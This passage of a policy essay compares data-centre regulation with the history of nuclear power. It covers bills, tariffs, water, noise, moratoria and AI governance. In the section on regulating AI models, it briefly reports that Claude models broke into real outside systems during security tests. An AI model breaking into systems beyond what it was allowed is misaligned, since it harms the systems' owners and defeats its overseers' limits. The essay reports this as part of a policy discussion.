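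The direction of that result is more believable than its size. The statistical link between highways and data centres is weak, although a test designed for that problem still ruled out an increase. Highways also attract factories and warehouses, which help to pay a utility's fixed costs, so some of the effect attributed to data centres may come from these other customers. Two of the three economists work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund.

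Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, similarly found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall in the states where demand grew most. Higher rates came mainly from the cost of poles, wires and other equipment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But the researchers warn that prices may not keep falling this way, because the savings depended on plentiful cheap energy. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, notes that PJM was an exception even in the Berkeley study. It also cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in some counties after their first data centre arrived.

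Forecasts are much less favourable. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of building all 371 data centres announced in Texas, with a combined capacity of 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour between May and October. A household that used 6,000 kilowatt-hours in those months would pay about $98 extra. Companies probably won't build all 371, but with a quarter of the capacity, higher wholesale prices alone would still add 0.67 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.12 cents for the full amount.

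| Study | Place and period | Method | Effect on households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | United States, 2019–24 | Statistical estimate of cause and effect | Rates about 6% lower |
| Berkeley Lab and Brattle | United States, 2019–24 | Comparison of states | Faster growth went with lower prices, except in PJM |
| Georgia Tech, cited by E3 | Some US counties | Before and after the first data centre | Small increase |
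| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, 2030 | Model of the grid and market | 1.28–2.26 cents more per kilowatt-hour, depending on the weather |
| JLARC | Virginia, 2040 | Forecast for Dominion Energy | $14–37 more a month |

The studies differ mainly because many utilities had spare capacity when data centres added demand in the past. The figures for 2019 to 2024 also end before PJM's high auction price took effect. In Virginia, JLARC found that data centres were paying their full share of costs in 2024, but it expected future growth to raise everyone's bills. Average electricity prices in the United States roughly tracked inflation until 2024, then rose faster than inflation in 2025 for reasons that varied by region, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*.

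The burden also depends on where the data centres are built. In the Texas model, adding 5 gigawatts of demand near Houston without new infrastructure left about 35 million kilowatt-hours unmet over a summer. Adding the same amount at Childress, in a poorly connected part of the state, left 18.7 billion unmet. A particular project can therefore be very expensive for the people who share its grid even when the national average is reassuring.

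### Large-load tariffs

Large-load tariffs are meant to stop a utility from building for a data centre that never arrives or that leaves early. A typical tariff requires the data centre company to sign a long contract, provide a financial guarantee and pay for most of the capacity it reserves, whether or not it uses that capacity.

Suppose the data centre behind the $100 million upgrade uses only half the power it asked for. If it pays according to use, it covers $50 million and each of the two million households pays $25. A tariff that charges it for at least 85% of the power it requested reduces each household's share to $7.50. AEP Ohio, a utility, adopted an 85% minimum in 2025 for contracts of up to 12 years. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had never been sure they would build.

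Indiana Michigan Power's tariff applies to sites that reserve at least 70 megawatts, or companies that reserve 150 megawatts in total. Regulators must approve any cut of more than 20% in a customer's reserved capacity, according to Utility Dive. Consumer advocates welcomed the settlement behind the tariff as a landmark, The Indiana Lawyer reported in *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*. The settlement left the question of how to divide costs between data centres and other customers to later cases.

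Even a strict tariff doesn't cover every cost. A power line can last 40 years, so a 12-year contract leaves 28 years in which other customers might have to pay for it. Tariffs for grid costs also don't prevent higher wholesale prices, which account for 68% of the household increase in the Texas model. Making data centres pay for every new transmission line there would remove at most the other 32% of that increase.

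### Indiana's "80/20" law and the Google contract

The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1007* (2025) gave utilities a faster way to get projects for large customers approved. In exchange, the customer must reimburse at least 80% of the project costs "reasonably allocable" to that customer. The law covers customers that need more than 150 megawatts, or 5% of the utility's peak demand if that is less, and that plan to invest over $500 million and employ at least 50 people. It also created a tax credit for manufacturers of small nuclear reactors.

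Under the "80/20" law, the data centre must pay at least 80% of the share of an upgrade that regulators assign to it, which may be less than 80% of the total cost. If regulators assign it the whole $100 million upgrade, the minimum payment is $80 million, and the remaining $20 million would cost each of the two million households $10. But if they decide that 40% of the upgrade benefits everyone, the minimum is 80% of $60 million, or $48 million, and households could pay the remaining $52 million, or $26 each. The law also requires protection for other customers, so regulators can demand more than the minimum.

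The 80% rule is also easy to avoid, because it applies to only one of the law's two fast routes and utilities can still use the older, slower procedures. Indiana Michigan Power took the other fast route in September 2025 (Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, *Order of the Commission*, 2026). It wanted up to 4,100 megawatts of new supply for data centres, which opponents said would cost more than $7 billion (Earthjustice, *Indiana Utility I&M Proposes More Than $7 Billion Generation Plan*). Indiana Public Media (2025) reported that consumer advocates couldn't tell how much of the cost the technology companies would pay.

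The law protects utilities better than it protects households. A petition under the 80% rule takes effect automatically if the commission doesn't decide within 150 days. Unless there is fraud, concealment or gross mismanagement, the utility may recover what it spends in reliance on the commission's approval, plus a return. So if a customer fails and its guarantees fall short, the utility's shareholders may not have to cover the loss.

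In April 2026, AES Indiana filed what appears to be the first petition under the 80% rule, for a Google data centre in Monrovia. The commission approved it on 7 October. Google agreed to pay all the costs of the extra supply for at least 15 years, according to *Google pays for what Google needs*, a page on AES Indiana's website. AES also expects Google to contribute about $770 million towards fixed costs that other customers would otherwise pay. New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center* reports that the contribution would be only about $300 million if Google used the minimum amount of power.

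Spread over 15 years, the larger sum comes to $96 a year for each of AES's 533,000 customers, and the smaller sum comes to $38. These averages include businesses and depend on AES's forecasts.

The main dispute is over transmission. According to Cassel (2026), in *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia*, a consumer group fears that other customers could pay for $74 million of upgrades. That would be a one-off cost of about $139 per customer, so they could still gain overall even if Google used the minimum. But outsiders can't easily check this, because AES kept the rates confidential. In *IURC Must Prioritize Public Interest in AES Indiana Data Center Proposal* (2026), the Citizens Action Coalition also asked the commission to make AES pass any windfall profits on to customers. A utility's extra revenue doesn't automatically lower bills until regulators reset its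 rates.

Secrecy causes a similar problem in Mississippi, where the utility Entergy says its contracts with large customers save money for everyone else. Earthjustice's *In the Dark* objects that the important filings are confidential. The savings may still be real. In Indiana, a power company has proposed a $59 million rate cut, which it credits to data centres and other large customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Indiana power provider proposes $59 million rate cut for state*.

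### The White House pledge

On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies accepted the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they "guarantee" that their data centres' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. They promise to provide their own supply and to pay for all new delivery infrastructure, even if they don't use the power.

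As written, this promise is more generous than Indiana's law, since it covers all the costs and the final effect on bills. But the proclamation has no penalty for breaking the promise and no method for measuring whether household costs have risen, and the promise doesn't cover developers that didn't sign.

Timing is another gap. If a data centre opens in 2027 and the power station meant to supply it opens in 2031, other customers face four years of tighter supply and higher prices, even though the company could still say it had paid for everything it needed. The pledge covers only electricity, and one way to keep it is to build gas turbines on site. In the Texas model, allowing gas plants beside data centres reduces the household price increase from 1.64 cents to 0.92 cents, but it also exposes people living nearby to the exhaust.

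### Water

Data centres use a small share of the country's water, but they can strain a single town's supply. Berkeley Lab estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, mostly for cooling. Public water systems deliver about 39 billion gallons a day, so this was roughly 0.1% of a year's supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons in 2021, about 29% of the city's total. JLARC found that most data centres in Virginia use no more water than a large office building, though a few use far more.

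Nuclear plants use more water than data centres of the same capacity. A reactor with cooling towers evaporates roughly 670 gallons per megawatt-hour, or about 5 billion gallons a year for a one-gigawatt plant. At the 2023 average, a gigawatt of data centres would use about 800 million gallons a year on site. Reactors usually take their water from a river, lake or the sea. Data centres often draw on the same treated supply as homes, so they can strain a town's pipes and treatment works even though they use much less water.

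Low water pressure near a data centre doesn't prove the data centre caused it. A woman in Mansfield, Georgia, told the BBC in 2025 that her well had failed after Meta built a data centre about 400 yards away. Meta commissioned a study, which concluded that the site had not harmed the groundwater. A study Meta paid for won't persuade everyone. Measuring water levels before construction would settle such disputes much better.

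Companies can use less water by recirculating it or cooling with air, but air cooling generally takes more electricity. A rule that saves water in a wet region could therefore do more harm than good if the extra power comes from coal.

### Noise and gas turbines

The usual complaint about data-centre noise is a low, constant hum from cooling fans. Local noise limits often fail to restrict it because they use a decibel scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound. A 63-hertz hum at 75 decibels counts as only about 49 on this scale, below a typical night-time limit of 55, so a data centre can obey the law and still keep people awake. Few public measurements of data-centre noise exist, and one of the best-known cases, in Granbury, Texas, involves a bitcoin mine rather than an AI data centre.

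Noise is also much cheaper to prevent than to correct. Doubling the distance from a small source cuts the level by about 6 decibels, so a developer can greatly reduce the noise neighbours hear by planning to put the fans farther away before construction. JLARC recommended letting Virginia's local governments require a sound study before they approve a site.

Gas turbines are a more serious health concern. xAI began running turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, about a year before it received an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. In July 2025 the county permitted 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts and limited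 their nitrogen oxide emissions to 87 tons a year. Per megawatt, that limit is about a tenth of the opponents' estimate, so pollution controls can cut emissions sharply without stopping the project.

The evidence on air quality is mixed. The city tested three sites in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but it didn't measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data and reported that peak nitrogen dioxide near the data centre had risen by 79%. Peaks can reflect a few bad days, and the area has other industrial sources, so neither result shows how much the turbines harmed anyone.

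National estimates of data centre emissions tend to leave out on-site power. A Harvard study covered by Heatmap linked grid-connected data centres to more greenhouse gas emissions in a year than Denmark produces, but it did not count diesel generators or private gas plants.

### How nuclear power shared its burdens

Nuclear companies did not pay all their own costs either. Georgia Power began charging customers for financing the new Vogtle reactors in 2011, more than a decade before the first one opened, and a typical household paid over $900 this way. In December 2023, state regulators let the company add about $7.6 billion of construction costs to its rates and left roughly $2.6 billion to its shareholders. MIT Climate's *The nuclear price tag* cites an Atlanta Journal-Constitution article whose headline reported that the public would pay the "bulk of Plant Vogtle costs".

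The two reactors raised a typical household's bill by about $14 a month, or $170 a year. That is more than three times the $50 in the example of the $100 million upgrade, though Georgia's customers get electricity in return. Those customers also carried the risk of cost overruns, which a good large-load tariff would place on the data-centre company.

Taxpayers also share some of the risk. The federal government recently lent nearly $27 billion to Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, for gas plants, power lines and work on six existing reactors. Officials expect the cheaper borrowing to save customers $7 billion, but taxpayers could lose money if the company fails to repay.

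The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all American reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide who pays. The arrangement guarantees victims a large fund, but $16 billion is less than a tenth of what the Japanese government estimates the Fukushima accident will cost.

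The limit amounts to a subsidy, and its value depends on how likely accidents are. Suppose a serious accident costs $200 billion and each reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of one every year. The expected damage above the limit is:

($200 billion − $16 billion) ÷ 20,000 = $9.2 million per reactor per year

The limit on what a nuclear plant's neighbours can claim in court acts as a subsidy, which one estimate puts at about 0.12 cents per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was much lower, at about $600,000 per reactor per year. By either estimate the subsidy is a small part of the price of nuclear electricity, but the limit leaves people near a reactor exposed to a very large loss. Data-centre companies have no equivalent limit.

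Nuclear waste shows that charging companies for a burden doesn't guarantee that anyone will deal with it. From 1983 to 2014, nuclear utilities paid the federal government 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to dispose of their used fuel, and recovered the fee from customers. The government promised to start collecting the fuel in 1998 but never did. Taxpayers have since paid the utilities more than $10 billion in damages. Heatmap notes that the country has had no formal plan since 2009, when the Obama administration stopped work on a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The fuel therefore remains at the plants, in communities that never agreed to store it indefinitely.

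### Is charging for these costs over-regulation?

Charging a data centre for a power line it needs mostly moves a cost from one party to another, unlike the safety rules that nuclear advocates blame for making reactors expensive. It can even reduce total costs, because a company that pays for its own line has a reason to build where the grid is strong. The Trump administration evidently sees a difference too, since it launched the pledge but opposed the pause in Texas.

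Such a charge would not stop many projects. A gigawatt of AI data centres has to earn $7 billion to $12 billion a year, and an extra $100 million a year is only around 1% of that. A project that can't afford the charge was probably worth less than the resources it would have used.

The pledge to leave household costs unchanged covers more than the cost of what the data centre uses. When new demand raises wholesale prices, part of the extra money households pay goes to the owners of existing power stations. That part is a transfer rather than an extra cost to society, and nobody asks a new factory or housing estate to compensate the whole region for it. There may be good political reasons to protect households anyway, but charging data centres for the full price increase could discourage some that are worth building.

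Charges for pollution and noise are easier to justify, because the company would otherwise ignore these harms. Such charges can still go too far. Requiring controls that cut a turbine's emissions by 90% is easy to defend in a crowded city, but requiring the company to remove the last few tons might not be.

A sensible charge can also do damage if it keeps changing, as reactor rules did in the 1970s. If a state rewrote its tariff after a company had finished a data centre, the company could no longer choose a different site or drop the project cheaply.

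## Would a halt to data-centre building be as hard to reverse?

Companies could probably recover quickly from a one-year halt to data-centre building in a few states. A national halt lasting several years would be harder to reverse, though for different reasons than with reactors. According to the nuclear argument, a pause becomes permanent because the people and factories that do the building disappear. America's reactor builders did largely disappear, but over decades and without a national ban on new reactors.

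### How the reactor builders disappeared

Reactors need parts and skills that few other industries will pay for. Once utilities stopped placing orders in 1978, a factory that made reactor parts eventually had to find other work or close, and experienced engineers retired with nobody to train. Restarting is slow because suppliers and utilities wait for each other. EPRI, the utilities' research institute, reports that suppliers hesitate to invest without clear signs of demand, and that many are no longer qualified to make nuclear components. Utilities have good reason not to order a reactor until a supplier has shown it can make the parts.

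The largest parts were the hardest to replace. Reactor pressure vessels need huge steel forgings, and by 2009 the United States could no longer make the biggest ones, according to IndustryWeek's *U.S. Cedes Capability for Largest Nuclear Forgings* (2009). Electricity Forum's *Nuclear revival bumps against atrophy* reports that Japan Steel, a leading supplier, could make only five sets a year. It also quotes Sharon Squassoni of the Carnegie Endowment, who told Congress that nuclear manufacturing had withered worldwide. American rules can't have been the only cause of a worldwide decline. Piercy's *The U.S. nuclear supply chain* (2020) lists cost overruns, public opposition and Three Mile Island among the causes.

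Individual workers are easier to replace. According to the Nuclear Fabrication Consortium's *Nuclear Fabrication Supply Chain*, nuclear manufacturers train welders for another 6 to 18 months after welding school. But an industry that trained new welders would still lack managers who had finished a reactor.

The best evidence that the loss mattered comes from the Vogtle project in Georgia. In 2008 Westinghouse chose the Shaw Group, a metal fabricator, to make components for the new reactors. Shaw's only nuclear experience came from buying a bankrupt company that had already lost its nuclear assets, according to World Politics Review's *The U.S. Nuclear Energy Revival Has a Major Blind Spot*. Shaw's new factory in Louisiana then failed to deliver what the project needed.

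*Global Trends of ASME "N-Stamp" Certifications for Nuclear Component Vendors*, from Sandia National Laboratories, is more optimistic. It counted the quality certificates that nuclear manufacturers obtained between 1989 and 2020, found that American companies still received the most, and called the country's component industry "alive and well". But Devanney points out in *The N-stamp* that Shaw held three of these certificates. A certificate shows that a company has passed an audit of its procedures, which is weak evidence that it can build a reactor. An executive at the French company Areva gave a more plausible account in IndustryWeek's *Nuclear Revival Falls into a Lull*, saying that a small American supply chain had survived, mostly by making parts for existing plants.

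Reactor builders survived a short pause much better than a long one. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling in 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission stopped licensing reactors for 18 months, yet utilities ordered more than 40 in 1974. The industry lost its ability to build because it then went 30 years without a new order, in large part because demand for electricity was weak. When Pfeiffer argued in the Washington Examiner that moratoria would make delays to data centres permanent, he was using the effects of a 30-year gap to predict those of a much shorter one.

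### What data-centre builders would need to restart

| | Reactor | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 6 years for a well-run American plant in the 1980s; over a decade at Vogtle | 12–18 months for a typical building |
| Main parts | Many made to nuclear standards; few forges can make the largest | Computers sold worldwide, and ordinary electrical and cooling equipment |
| Workers | Some need extra nuclear training | Mostly the same trades that build factories and offices |
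| Life of the main equipment | Decades | About 5 years |
| Main suppliers | Westinghouse and General Electric for most American reactors | Five large sellers of AI chips |
| Moving the project | Must stay on its customers' grid | Possible between states; harder between countries |

Data-centre building is much easier to restart in most of these respects. An electrician who loses work on a data centre can wire a hospital and come back later, and companies that make transformers or cooling equipment have other customers. New entrants can also learn quickly. The developer DataOne had never built an American data centre when it promised the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey campus in four months. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that it took 10 or 11 months, which was late but still fast for the industry.

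Construction is only the last stage, though. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis say it can take more than four years from buying the land to opening a data centre. If companies can keep arranging land and power during a pause, they can start building as soon as it ends. But Texas has also held up grid connections and environmental permits, so its pause could delay data centres for longer than the pause itself lasts.

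The short life of AI chips makes it easier to catch up after a halt. Nvidia's H100 led the boom of 2023, but by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A country that missed a year of construction would mainly have missed chips that would soon be outdated. A company that had already bought the chips would be worse off, because they would lose about a fifth of their useful life during a year in a warehouse.

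Whether a country catches up depends on how fast it can build after the halt. Suppose it adds 1 unit of computing power in the first year, and its additions would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, to 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units. If it adds nothing in the second year, it ends that year with 1 unit instead of 3.5. If it then returns to its original schedule, adding 6.25 units in the third year and 15.6 in the fourth, it ends those years 26% and 10% behind. But if it has to resume where it left off, adding 2.5 units in the third year and 6.25 in the fourth, it stays a year behind and never has more than 40% of the computing power it would have had.

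Recovery is more likely to be fast after a halt in one state, because construction elsewhere keeps suppliers in business. A national halt could threaten those suppliers. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026). Chip makers facing the loss of that market might cancel new factories, which take years to build. Chips may replace buildings and power as the industry's main constraint as early as 2027 or 2028, according to *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026). Data centres therefore most resemble reactors in having few suppliers for their most specialised part.

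Ulrik Horn made a similar comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he objected to the casual use of nuclear power as a warning against regulating AI. Another commenter replied that over-regulation had played a huge part in making nuclear power uncompetitive. Horn accepted that rules that kept changing during construction could have done serious damage, and said he would defer to experts on how much.

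He then described what the same history would look like for AI. Constantly changing rules would interrupt large training runs, AI would fail to compete with human workers, and the experts would leave. By then, repealing the rules would not revive the industry, because nobody would remember how to build the models affordably. Horn found this unconvincing because there is "probably much more path dependency in nuclear", meaning that past setbacks limit what the industry can do later. He thought slow vaccine development was a better example of regulation holding back progress.

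Horn didn't give his reasons in detail, but the differences in construction time, parts and skills support his view. AI companies seem unlikely to forget how to train models while they still run them every day. But his scenario is about AI models and leaves out chip factories, where a long halt could do lasting damage.

### How much have restrictions slowed construction?

The world's computing capacity is still growing fast. *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November it reported that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

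Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, but restrictions can't explain the slowdown that followed. Bryce's database has only nine American rejections or restrictions in 2024. Growth in 2023 was probably exceptional because companies were rushing to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI also found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

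These figures rule out a collapse, but they could easily miss a smaller effect. If restrictions had prevented a tenth of the latest year's sales, growth without them would have been about 2.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold, a difference that estimates this rough might not reveal. The figures are also global, so they wouldn't change if a project moved from Ohio to Canada. Nvidia's latest results run only to July, before the Texas pause began.

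SemiAnalysis reviewed individual data-centre projects in places with moratoria and found in October that three were likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three account for 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in such places, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027. Most of the other projects already had their permits or wouldn't need them until the moratorium had ended. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and doesn't publish all its data, so outsiders can't fully check the count.

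Figures from the research firm Sightline look worse for the industry. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, although the firm had recorded only nine cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Pfeiffer repeats a claim, also based on Sightline's data, that half of the capacity planned for 2026 was delayed or cancelled. Sightline had estimated that only 5 of the 12 gigawatts due that year were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues checked satellite images and concluded that the two largest technology companies alone were building more than that.

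Rules can still cause long delays to serious projects. Oracle planned to run a campus in New Mexico on its own gas turbines. The state postponed its decision on the turbines after receiving about 7,155 public comments, and Oracle switched to fuel cells. After this, in June 2026, Oracle told investors that the campus would be ready in the first half of 2027. The fuel cells needed a new gas pipeline. The state wouldn't allow it across its land, and federal regulators then ordered a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

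The Texas pause could have a much larger effect than all the local bans so far. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts that the United States will add 62 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2028, nearly 30% of it in Texas. Construction has yet to start on most of the national total. The state's grid operator plans to finish its audit on 10 December, but that won't automatically restart permits. Hinojosa, Governor Abbott's Democratic challenger in the November election, campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature acts, which could extend the freeze to nearly a year. If all the Texas capacity due in 2028 slipped, about 18 gigawatts would be delayed, eight times the 2.3 gigawatts held up by local moratoria. That is an upper limit, since some of those projects already have their permits.

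### Where a refused data centre goes

When a utility cancelled a reactor that its customers needed, the replacement electricity had to come from the same grid, often from coal. A data centre can serve its users from much farther away, so a company that loses one site can build at another. Turner Lee and West point out that slowing construction won't stop the demand for computing power.

People on both sides of the debate expect projects to move. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to a ban by building in neighbouring states with weaker protections, and calls for a federal moratorium for that reason. If a refused project moves, a local ban doesn't reduce the national total of noise, water use or pollution. At the death rates given earlier, moving a one-gigawatt data centre from a grid that would power it with gas to one that would burn extra coal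 could cause about 170 more deaths a year.

Moving abroad is harder, but companies have a strong incentive to avoid delay. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the finances of data centres in different countries. They estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in the model, but a one-year delay drops the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

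That ranking assumes a delay to American projects in general, so it is a reason to worry about a national halt but weak evidence about a ban in one county. The model also measures profit and leaves out much of the risk of building abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy themselves calculate that the Emirates would fall to fourth if a war slowed projects there by 18 months.

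### Would China gain?

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called New York's data-centre pause "backwards", and Senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins" (Bennett 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*). House Speaker Mike Johnson later said that any moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its competitive edge (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Qi writes for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times and quotes Chinese experts who reply that both sides of the American debate want to hold China back.

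Fetterman's warning is implausible for New York alone. Even if all 2.3 gigawatts delayed by local moratoria were never built, the United States would still open about 36 gigawatts in 2027. Many refused projects will also move to other states or to allied countries, which would not help China.

A national halt would be more serious. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and all other countries have 25. If the United States added none while the others grew 2.6-fold a year, they would have 65 units after one year and 169 after two. That calculation overstates the danger, because much of the growth would be in friendly countries, and because American companies could still add computing power by putting newer chips in existing data centres. Barkin and colleagues also found that about three-quarters of the capacity due in the leading states in 2027 was already under construction,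 so a ban that spared those projects would have little effect before 2028.

China also seems to lack chips more than places to put them. Epoch AI found that trade records for 2024 and 2025 were consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. That is small next to the $670 billion the largest American technology companies are spending on computing this year, but people wouldn't risk smuggling chips if they could easily buy them legally. An American halt would therefore help China most if it left chip makers with unsold stock and the American government then relaxed export controls or failed to stop more smuggling.

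Even so, the American lead is short enough for a long national halt to matter. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. A halt that eventually slowed American developers by a year could use up that lead. Nuclear power offers little guidance here, because China's reactors don't take electricity away from Americans, whereas a rival's lead in cyberattacks could harm them directly.

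### When is it worth waiting?

If a pause is reversible, it can be worth more than building at once, because people can use the time to find out whether a project is a good idea. Suppose a data centre has a 70% chance of being worth +100 to society and a 30% chance of being worth −150, perhaps because it would overload the grid. Building it now is worth, on average:

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25

Now suppose that a one-year study would reveal which kind of project it is, but that the delay would reduce its value by 10%. The government would then approve only a good project, so waiting is worth:

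0.7 × 100 × 0.9 = 63

Waiting is much better in this example because it avoids the bad outcome. But the pause might also destroy the option to build, for instance because the developer leaves or the builders disappear. If the chance of that is q, waiting is worth 63 × (1 − q), which is more than 25 as long as:

q < 1 − 25/63 ≈ 60%

The nuclear argument is that q is high. For the country as a whole, q is probably far below 60% when one state pauses for a year, since the builders and suppliers will still be there. It may be higher for a town, because developers can easily move elsewhere, which protects the country but makes the town more likely to lose the project. If there is a 70% chance that the developer will leave for good, waiting is worth only 19 to the town, and the town should decide now.

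The 10% loss may be too high for an ordinary data centre, since Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the cost of a year's delay at a little over 5% of a site's value. But they counted only the company's losses. If a delay also postponed an important medical discovery, the loss to society could be much larger.

The assumption that most favours waiting in the example is that a year of study is certain to settle the question. If the study provides no information, waiting is worth at most 22.5, so it is better to build now. If there is a 30% chance that the pause destroys the option, waiting is worthwhile only if the study has at least a one-in-three chance of settling the question. New York has at least ordered a review. The federal moratorium bill would instead make developers wait for Congress to pass AI legislation, which could take years and wouldn't in itself establish whether a particular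 data centre would overload the grid.

The calculation also assumes that nobody can limit the damage once a bad project is built. If the owner could fix or close it at a total loss of 20 instead of 150, building now would be worth 64, slightly more than waiting. The owner might be able to limit the loss this way if the problem is a noisy cooling system. That is less likely if the utility has already built a power station for the data centre, because other customers may have to keep paying for the station after the data centre closes.

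## What does nuclear regulation teach about regulating AI models?

A regulator can control a reactor's main hazard by controlling one building. The most serious risks people attribute to AI come from a model's behaviour, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control, and can arise wherever the model runs. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Limiting the size of the data centre would not have prevented the break-ins.

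### Limiting data centres to limit AI

A limit on data centres can make AI safer only indirectly, by leaving developers with less computing power than they want. It also restricts computers that do harmless work, such as weather forecasting, and does nothing about models that already exist. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers set during training that it needs to run. Anyone with suitable computers can then use it.

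Small data centres can also train powerful models. The federal moratorium bill would still allow new sites of 20 megawatts. Such a site could run about 14,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for each chip, the site would reach that number in:

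10²⁵ ÷ (14,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or about three weeks

The leading developers now use far more computing than that, so a halt would probably slow them down. But they would still have their existing data centres, and they keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If the computing needed for a given result halves every year, then after three years a company with no additional computing power could train models that would have needed eight times as much at the start.

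The case for using this tool anyway is that computing power is physical and countable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Sastry and colleagues' argument that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are tangible and come from a few suppliers. An inspector can count the chips in a building and estimate the largest model they could have trained. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that a thief who copies a finished model doesn't need the chips that trained it. Governments also start from a weaker position than they did with the atomic bomb. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

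These are good reasons to monitor what companies do with their chips, but weaker reasons to stop them from building data centres. A government could require data centres to report large training runs, or cap the size of those runs, and still allow new ones to be built.

A halt might also give companies that now oppose comprehensive AI legislation a reason to support it, because the moratorium bill would end the halt only when Congress passed such a law. But the halt also needs an act of Congress, and a majority willing to stop every large data centre could probably pass rules for AI models directly. The halt would help mainly if legislators agreed on the need for a law but wanted a year or two to work out the details. Even then, members who liked the halt could prolong it by refusing to pass the law.

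### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and selected 43. Most concern the early atomic age, rivalry between states or international agencies. A smaller, newer group covers how countries regulate the safety of nuclear plants and other hazardous industries. These researchers tend to recommend an outside regulator with technical expertise, and checks during development as well as before release. One suggests companies decide in advance which incidents they will have to report. Others would let private auditors check a company's security while public officials test its models' most dangerous abilities.

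Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic". It may be too optimistic, because her account of it includes no lesson about what the nuclear rules cost. That may be partly because she left out works that make no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, so she was less likely to include articles that cite nuclear power as a reason not to regulate AI.

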